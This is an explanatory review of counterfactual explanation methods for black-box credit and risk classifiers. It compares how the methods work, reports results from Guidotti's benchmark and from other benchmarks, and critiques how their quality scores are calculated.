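A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether income is above 14,000, until each case reaches a leaf with a predicted outcome. TBCE, the tree-based explainer, trains a tree to imitate the black box on the reference set. It then finds the leaves that predict a different outcome and ranks the paths to them by how many conditions the applicant fails to meet. For each path, it picks the closest known case in the leaf, resets any unchangeable features to the applicant's values and checks the result with the black box.

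The tree shows which conditions matter, and different paths can lead to different advice. The final check is essential because the tree only approximates the black box and may predict loan approval where the black box predicts refusal.

LORE, the rule-based method at the core of the XAI project, also uses a tree, but trains it only on cases similar to x. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues argue in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) that a black box may be very complicated overall but is probably simple in the neighbourhood of one case. LORE creates this neighbourhood by running a genetic algorithm twice, once for cases with the same decision as x and once for cases with a different one, so that the tree learns from a balanced set.

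The explanation consists of rules. In their example, a 22-year-old without a job or a car asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule behind the refusal is that the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and wants more than 5,000. LORE offers two counterfactual rules:

- The applicant is over 25 and wants at most 5,000.
- The applicant works as a clerk and owns a car.

Such rules are more informative than a single counterfactual because they give a range of values that should work. LORE searches for rules with as few unmet conditions as possible. Both of these rules have two, but the first does not help someone who needs the money this year.

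A more serious problem is that LORE's rules may not hold for the black box. Guidotti and colleagues define a counterfactual rule as one that changes the tree's prediction, but the black box may not change its decision too. The rules therefore do not automatically meet the review's requirement of validity, and someone would have to test cases that follow them on the black box.

Guidotti reviewed LORE but did not include it in the benchmark because his scores are calculated on individual cases, though he notes that LORE could supply these from the leaves of its tree. According to CORDIS, the project team later extended the method to images and time series and built GLocalX, which merges many local explanations into a global one.

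### Can an ensemble combine their strengths?

Since no strategy covers everything, one response is to run several and choose among the results. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2023) do this in *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers*, which first appeared in 2021. They borrow the idea from classifiers that combine many weak predictions. Their method, ECE, uses variants of BF, TBCE and GSG. They left out optimization methods as too computationally demanding.

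In the tests, ECE ran ten explainers chosen at random from these three types. Each one saw only a random sample of the known cases and of the changeable features, which makes their suggestions differ. ECE then picked up to k counterfactuals from the pool by maximizing

(number of distinct neighbours) − λ · (total distance from x).

Each chosen counterfactual's neighbours are the candidates most similar to it. Two nearly identical counterfactuals share most of their neighbours, so choosing both adds little to the first term. The second term favours counterfactuals close to the applicant.

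Guidotti and Ruggieri compared ECE with seven other explainers on four tabular datasets. It had the best average rank, and the difference was statistically significant. The separate scores were more mixed:

- ECE was one of four explainers that returned at least 80% of the counterfactuals requested.
- Its counterfactuals were more plausible than those of DiCE and BF, and about as plausible as CBCE's.
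- BF's were closer to the original case, while ECE's were farther apart from one another.
- DiCE, CBCE, BF and CEML had slightly higher discriminative power.
- ECE was slightly less stable than BF, although its designers expected the combination to bring stability.

ECE won by avoiding very bad results. The average rank weights every score equally, so someone who cares mostly about similarity could still prefer BF. The test supports the claim that combining explainers gives a good compromise, but not the paper's broader claim of a powerful method that covers all the desired qualities.

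### Training the search in advance

All the benchmarked methods run a new search for each applicant. *PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) does most of the computation beforehand. It first trains two models of the data, one of accepted cases and one of refused cases. Each is a probabilistic circuit, a type of model that can calculate exactly the probability it assigns to any combination of values. *PAR* then trains a neural network, the generator, to propose changes that make a refused case probable among the accepted ones and improbable among the refused ones. The training formula also rewards validity and discourages unnecessary changes.

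When an applicant arrives, the generator proposes a counterfactual in one step. PAR then tries to undo the changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the decision stays favourable. If the first proposal is not valid, PAR tries to repair it with single-feature changes. PAR sorts numerical features into bins, so the applicant gets an income range instead of an exact figure.

On data about German credit applicants, PAR with this final search always produced valid counterfactuals and took about one second for each. LiCE, a recent optimization method that also uses a probability model, took 2.9 seconds, and its counterfactuals were valid 99.13% of the time. On the income data, PAR took 1.1 seconds and LiCE took 17.7.

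In exchange for this speed, PAR made larger changes. On the credit data, it changed 3.59 features on average, compared with 1.22 for LiCE, and its counterfactuals were an average distance of 6.00 from the original case, compared with 0.47. Sabu and colleagues also report much better plausibility for PAR, but the scores are not directly comparable because they measured PAR with a model built on its own bins and the other methods with a different model.

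PAR needs a differentiable classifier, and users must retrain its generator if the list of unchangeable features changes. This is awkward for a bank whose customers have different limits. For example, only some may be able to move house.

In Guidotti's scheme, PAR would probably count as an exogenous optimization method. Guidotti puts FRACE, which trains a neural network to alter images, in the optimization group. But the label fits only PAR's training, because the final search for each applicant is heuristic. The scheme sorts methods by how they search but doesn't record when they do it, even though PAR gets its speed from that timing.

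## Which methods did best in the benchmark, and how far can the results be trusted?

Guidotti tested eleven of these methods on four public datasets about people. For each dataset he trained two black boxes, a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Dataset | What the black box predicts | Cases | Features | Accuracy, random forest | Accuracy, neural network |
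|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Income | 32,561 | 12 | 85% | 84% |
| compas | Risk of reoffending | 7,214 | 10 | 56% | 61% |
| fico | Credit risk | 10,459 | 23 | 68% | 67% |
| german | Loan decision | 1,000 | 20 | 76% | 81% |

Some of these black boxes are often wrong, but they can still be used to test counterfactual methods, because a counterfactual describes what the classifier does, whether or not its predictions are right.

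Guidotti tested the explainers on 100 unseen cases for each pairing of dataset and black box, 800 in total. He used default settings or those the explainers' inventors suggest. He varied k, the number of counterfactuals requested, and averaged the scores over all datasets and black boxes because he saw only minor differences between them.

These averages are not based on the same tests for every explainer. DiCE works only on differentiable classifiers, so its scores must come from the neural networks alone. WACH, CEM, CEGP and CEML cannot handle categorical features, so Guidotti gave them a yes/no column for each category. This turned the 12 features of the adult dataset into 103 columns.

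### The refused German loan

Guidotti first shows what the explainers return for one applicant. The neural network refused a loan of 3,271 marks to a 24-year-old man who rents his home and wants to buy domestic appliances. Each explainer had to find three counterfactuals.

| Explainer | What would have secured the loan |
|---|---|
| BF | No telephone (returned twice); a co-applicant |
| CEML | No telephone |
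| GSG | A co-applicant; a co-applicant and no job; no telephone |
| NNCE | A loan over 33 months instead of 20; a loan over 57 months |
| CBCE | Three sets of 3 to 7 changes |
| TBCE | Three sets of 3 to 5 changes |
| DiCE | Three sets of 5 to 12 changes, each making him about 11 years older |
| WACH, CEM, CEGP | Nothing, even after Guidotti tried other settings |

Giving up his telephone is a valid counterfactual that changes one feature, and that feature is listed as changeable, but it is still strange advice. It would be more useful to the bank, which might want to know why having a telephone counts against a customer in its classifier. DiCE's advice is useless to him because it requires changing his age and, in one counterfactual, his sex as well.

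Guidotti suggests that GSG's counterfactuals are perhaps the best because they are varied, fairly minimal and actionable. But in one of them the applicant loses his job, so a counterfactual that changes only features listed as changeable may still be poor advice.

The numbers in this example need some caution. The applicant is listed as having 1.40 existing loans at the bank, which is impossible and probably results from rescaling the data. NNCE's results are also odd. It copies real customers and then restores the seven unchangeable features, so two customers would have to match the applicant on every changeable feature except duration, which is very unlikely among 1,000 people.

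### Results by quality

Guidotti reports averages separately for two groups of explainers. One group consists of six explainers from existing software libraries and CBCE, which he programmed himself.

| Quality | Best | Worst, or other results |
|---|---|---|
| Number returned | DiCE, CBCE and BF, with at least 80% of those requested | The others often found none |
| Similarity | CEGP, WACH | |
| Minimality | CEM, BF | |
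| Diversity | DiCE, CBCE | Explainers that return one counterfactual score zero |
| Plausibility | CEM, CEGP, WACH | CBCE did better than DiCE and BF |
| Discriminative power | DiCE, CBCE, BF, CEML | |
| Actionability | BF, CBCE | The others returned few actionable counterfactuals |
| Stability across similar cases | CEML | CBCE was the least stable |
| Stability across repeated runs | | DiCE was the least stable |
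| Running time | BF | The others took over a minute on average |

CBCE had the best trade-off between plausibility and discriminative power, and BF had the best trade-off between similarity and diversity. BF was surprisingly fast for a brute-force search because, as Guidotti explains, its default settings let it change at most two features.

The other group consists of GSG, NNCE, TBCE, RCE and several versions of BF, all in his own code. These return only valid and actionable counterfactuals by design. GSG and NNCE almost always found as many as requested. GSG produced the counterfactuals closest to the original case, while BF changed the fewest features because it strictly limits how many can change. TBCE and a version of NNCE that searches only 100 known cases gave the most diverse counterfactuals. GSG and RCE, which both use random numbers, were unstable across repeated runs. RCE, NNCE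 and the version of BF that changes two features were the slowest, at more than 20 seconds on average.

For GSG and NNCE, Guidotti also changed the distance function that guides the search. Replacing straight-line distance with cosine distance for the numerical features made the counterfactuals more diverse but less similar to the original case. Cosine distance compares the proportions between values and ignores their size. An applicant with an income of 10,000 and debts of 1,000 is therefore at distance zero from one with 20,000 and 2,000, so the "nearest" cases can differ greatly from the original. Changing the distance for categorical features made little difference.

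### What the scores can hide

WACH and CEGP had the best average distances, although they often found no counterfactual. Guidotti's formula averages only over the counterfactuals that an explainer finds, so it leaves out failed searches. Suppose five applicants need a change of 0.2 to get a loan and five need a change of 1.0. An explainer that finds the closest counterfactual for all ten has an average distance of 0.6. One that finds it only for the five applicants who need the smaller change has an average of 0.2, although it did no better for any applicant.

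This problem follows from the formula, but we can't tell from the formula how much it affected the ranking. Guidotti warns of a similar bias in the stability scores of WACH, CEM and CEGP, but does not extend the warning to their distances. Averaging distance only over valid counterfactuals is still common. *FlowCF* (2026), for example, does this, though it also reports the success rate.

Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, deal with this by ranking every failure last. On datasets with both numerical and categorical features, the explainer CADEX found realistic counterfactuals for 597 of 1,000 cases, at an average distance of 11.25. SEDC found them for only 114 cases, but at an average distance of 2.19. CADEX ranks first for distance because it succeeded far more often. This rule has the opposite bias, since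 any counterfactual, however distant, ranks above a failure. Comparing two explainers only on the cases that both solved, and reporting failures separately, would avoid both biases.

The plausibility score has a different weakness because its formula favours counterfactuals that barely differ from a typical case. Guidotti infers from the results that a single counterfactual is more likely to be plausible than one of many. But WACH and CEGP also produced the counterfactuals closest to the original cases, and that alone could explain their plausibility scores.

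Other measures support this suspicion. In *CARLA* (2021), Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues count how many of the five known cases nearest to each counterfactual get the same decision as the counterfactual. For a neural network on the adult data, the share was 23% for WACH, 26% for CEM and 71% for DiCE, so most of the people near a WACH counterfactual still got the unfavourable decision. CEM reached 95% on another dataset, but 93% of the people there had the favourable outcome, which makes a high share easy to get. *CEL*, which uses a density model, also warns that WACH's close counterfactuals may be uncommon combinations of values. Using a similar measure, Sabu and colleagues find that more plausible counterfactuals are often farther from the original case.

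Discriminative power was low for all the methods. Among the explainers Guidotti programmed himself, all except one version of TBCE scored between 0.54 and 0.65, which he describes as in line with the library explainers. The test uses equal numbers of cases with each decision, so guessing would score 0.5. Even at 0.65, a person who reasoned like the simple classifier would misjudge about one case in three.

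Guidotti also concludes that less plausible counterfactuals seem better at showing what drives a decision. The formula suggests another possible reason for this pattern. If an explainer finds no counterfactuals, the simple classifier has only x to learn from, so it gives every case the same label and scores exactly 0.5. Counting failures this way would lower the scores of WACH, CEM and CEGP, which have the best plausibility scores. DiCE, CBCE and BF also supply several counterfactuals, so the classifier has more examples to learn from.

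The stability formula may also be unfair to CBCE and DiCE, because it makes varied counterfactuals look unstable. DiCE did badly on repeated runs in Guidotti's benchmark, but Mazzine and Martens got identical counterfactuals from it every time. The formula cannot fully explain the poor results, because Guidotti found TBCE stable across repeated runs even though its counterfactuals were diverse.

These problems weaken the case for trying endogenous explainers first. CBCE is the only endogenous method among the library explainers, and Guidotti does not print plausibility scores for NNCE and TBCE, the other methods that draw on real cases. The advice is still sensible because endogenous explainers are simple and check their results with the black box, but the benchmark does not show that they are generally better.

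Guidotti describes the benchmark as only a showcase, so it is fair that it doesn't give a definitive ranking. That caveat is a weaker defence of his general findings, such as the claim that endogenous methods have the best trade-off between similarity, diversity and plausibility.

### Do other benchmarks agree?

Two benchmarks from 2021 show how the field looked when Guidotti was writing. Two newer ones appeared in June and July 2026. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared the most methods, and *CEL* used more varied data.

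| Benchmark | Methods | Datasets | Black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 11 | 3 | Neural network, logistic regression |
| Mazzine and Martens | 10 | 22 | Neural network |
| Guidotti | 11 | 4 | Neural network, random forest |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 27 | 4 | Two neural networks, linear model, random forest |
| *CEL* | 14 | 18 | Mainly neural network and logistic regression |

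The published version of CARLA includes several explainers that Guidotti did not test, such as FACE and REVISE, although he says he covered all of CARLA's explainers.

Guidotti found that CEM and WACH often failed. In the main results of Pawelczyk and colleagues, CEM always succeeded, and so did WACH, except with the neural network on the adult data, where it succeeded half the time. The results may differ because Pawelczyk and colleagues searched for good settings and reduced each categorical feature to two values, while Guidotti used default settings and many yes/no columns.

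Ahmed and colleagues, who used published settings and up to 50 cases for each combination, got results closer to Guidotti's. With a standard neural network, WACH succeeded in 44% of cases on the adult data, 70% on credit data and 74% on compas. Its average distance on the adult data was 0.11, one of the lowest, so WACH again combined short distances with many failures. DiCE always succeeded, at an average distance of 2.16.

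A method's ranking for distance can depend heavily on the set-up. Growing spheres, the method behind GSG, produced the closest counterfactuals in Guidotti's second group, and Mazzine and Martens also ranked it first for distance over all their datasets. But Ahmed and colleagues found that it had the largest average distance of all the methods, 4.04, with the standard neural network on the adult data.

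How a method treats categories probably matters here. Mazzine and Martens tested 3,925 cases and, unlike Guidotti, checked whether each counterfactual was realistic. For instance, no value could lie outside the range in the data, and nobody could have two blood types at once. Growing spheres lost 77% of its counterfactuals under these rules because it treats yes/no columns as ordinary numbers. The success rate of CADEX, the most successful explainer, fell from 90% of cases to 65%.

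**Number of changes.** DiCE changed many features in the German loan example. Yet *CEL* found that it changed the fewest of the methods compared, and Pawelczyk and colleagues also rank it among the best. When they undid changes one at a time, using the neural network on the adult data, DiCE averaged about 0.5 unnecessary changes per counterfactual, compared with about 4 for CEM and WACH. The results may differ because Guidotti asked for several counterfactuals at once. DiCE's formula rewards differences between them, which it can create by changing more features.

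**Speed.** On the adult data, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that DiCE took 0.13 seconds per case. Ahmed and colleagues report 265 seconds for up to 50 cases, or at least 5 seconds each, and Guidotti found that it took more than a minute on average. These differences probably come from the software, settings and computers as much as from the method. The benchmarks agree more closely about CEGP, which *CEL* found to be the slowest of the single-case methods it tested, at 474 seconds on average.

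**Methods that use real cases.** *CEL* includes the method Guidotti calls CBCE, but names it SACE. Its counterfactuals were the most realistic but much farther from the original case than those of other methods. This partly supports his advice, based on a measure of plausibility that does not depend only on closeness. The evidence from Ahmed and colleagues is mixed. Diverse Dist., which starts from known cases, succeeded every time with the neural network and took about a second or less for each set of cases. FACE, which links the applicant to a real case through small steps, produced no usable results on the adult data.

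The newer benchmarks also have problems. Ahmed and colleagues report an average distance of 0.44 for DiCE with a neural network on compas, but 1.33 when they repeat the test with four random samples. They describe the variation between samples as minor, but minor variation would not explain the threefold gap between the two tables. Unusually, they also checked whether their versions of the methods reproduce the original results. For growing spheres, only one of four comparable figures came within 15% of the original.

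No benchmark found a method that was best at everything. There is also some agreement about which qualities conflict. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight methods on 140 datasets and finds that making counterfactuals more plausible often makes them less diverse, especially when features depend strongly on one another. This fits Guidotti's observation that a single counterfactual tends to be more plausible than several, although his own score is poor evidence for it.

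### Choosing without a winner

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, argues that the measures are part of what makes methods difficult to evaluate. Researchers agree that a counterfactual must be valid, but have no clear guidelines for which other measures to use. Many methods, especially those based on optimization, are designed to do well on particular measures. The inventors of a method usually show that it beats older ones on measures they selected themselves. A method that beats others in its own paper can therefore do worse than them in a benchmark that uses different measures.

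Stefanowski recommends running several good explainers and discarding any counterfactual that another one matches or beats on every measure and beats on at least one. The rest form a Pareto front. If too many remain, a program can pick the one closest to an imaginary counterfactual that has the best score on every measure. Unlike the ensemble that Guidotti and Ruggieri built, this method does not require a fixed weight for distance.

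For the German applicant, this procedure could remove BF's duplicate and any long list of changes that another counterfactual beats on every measure. It would probably keep the advice to give up his telephone, because it requires so few changes. He would still have to decide whether that advice is useful to him.
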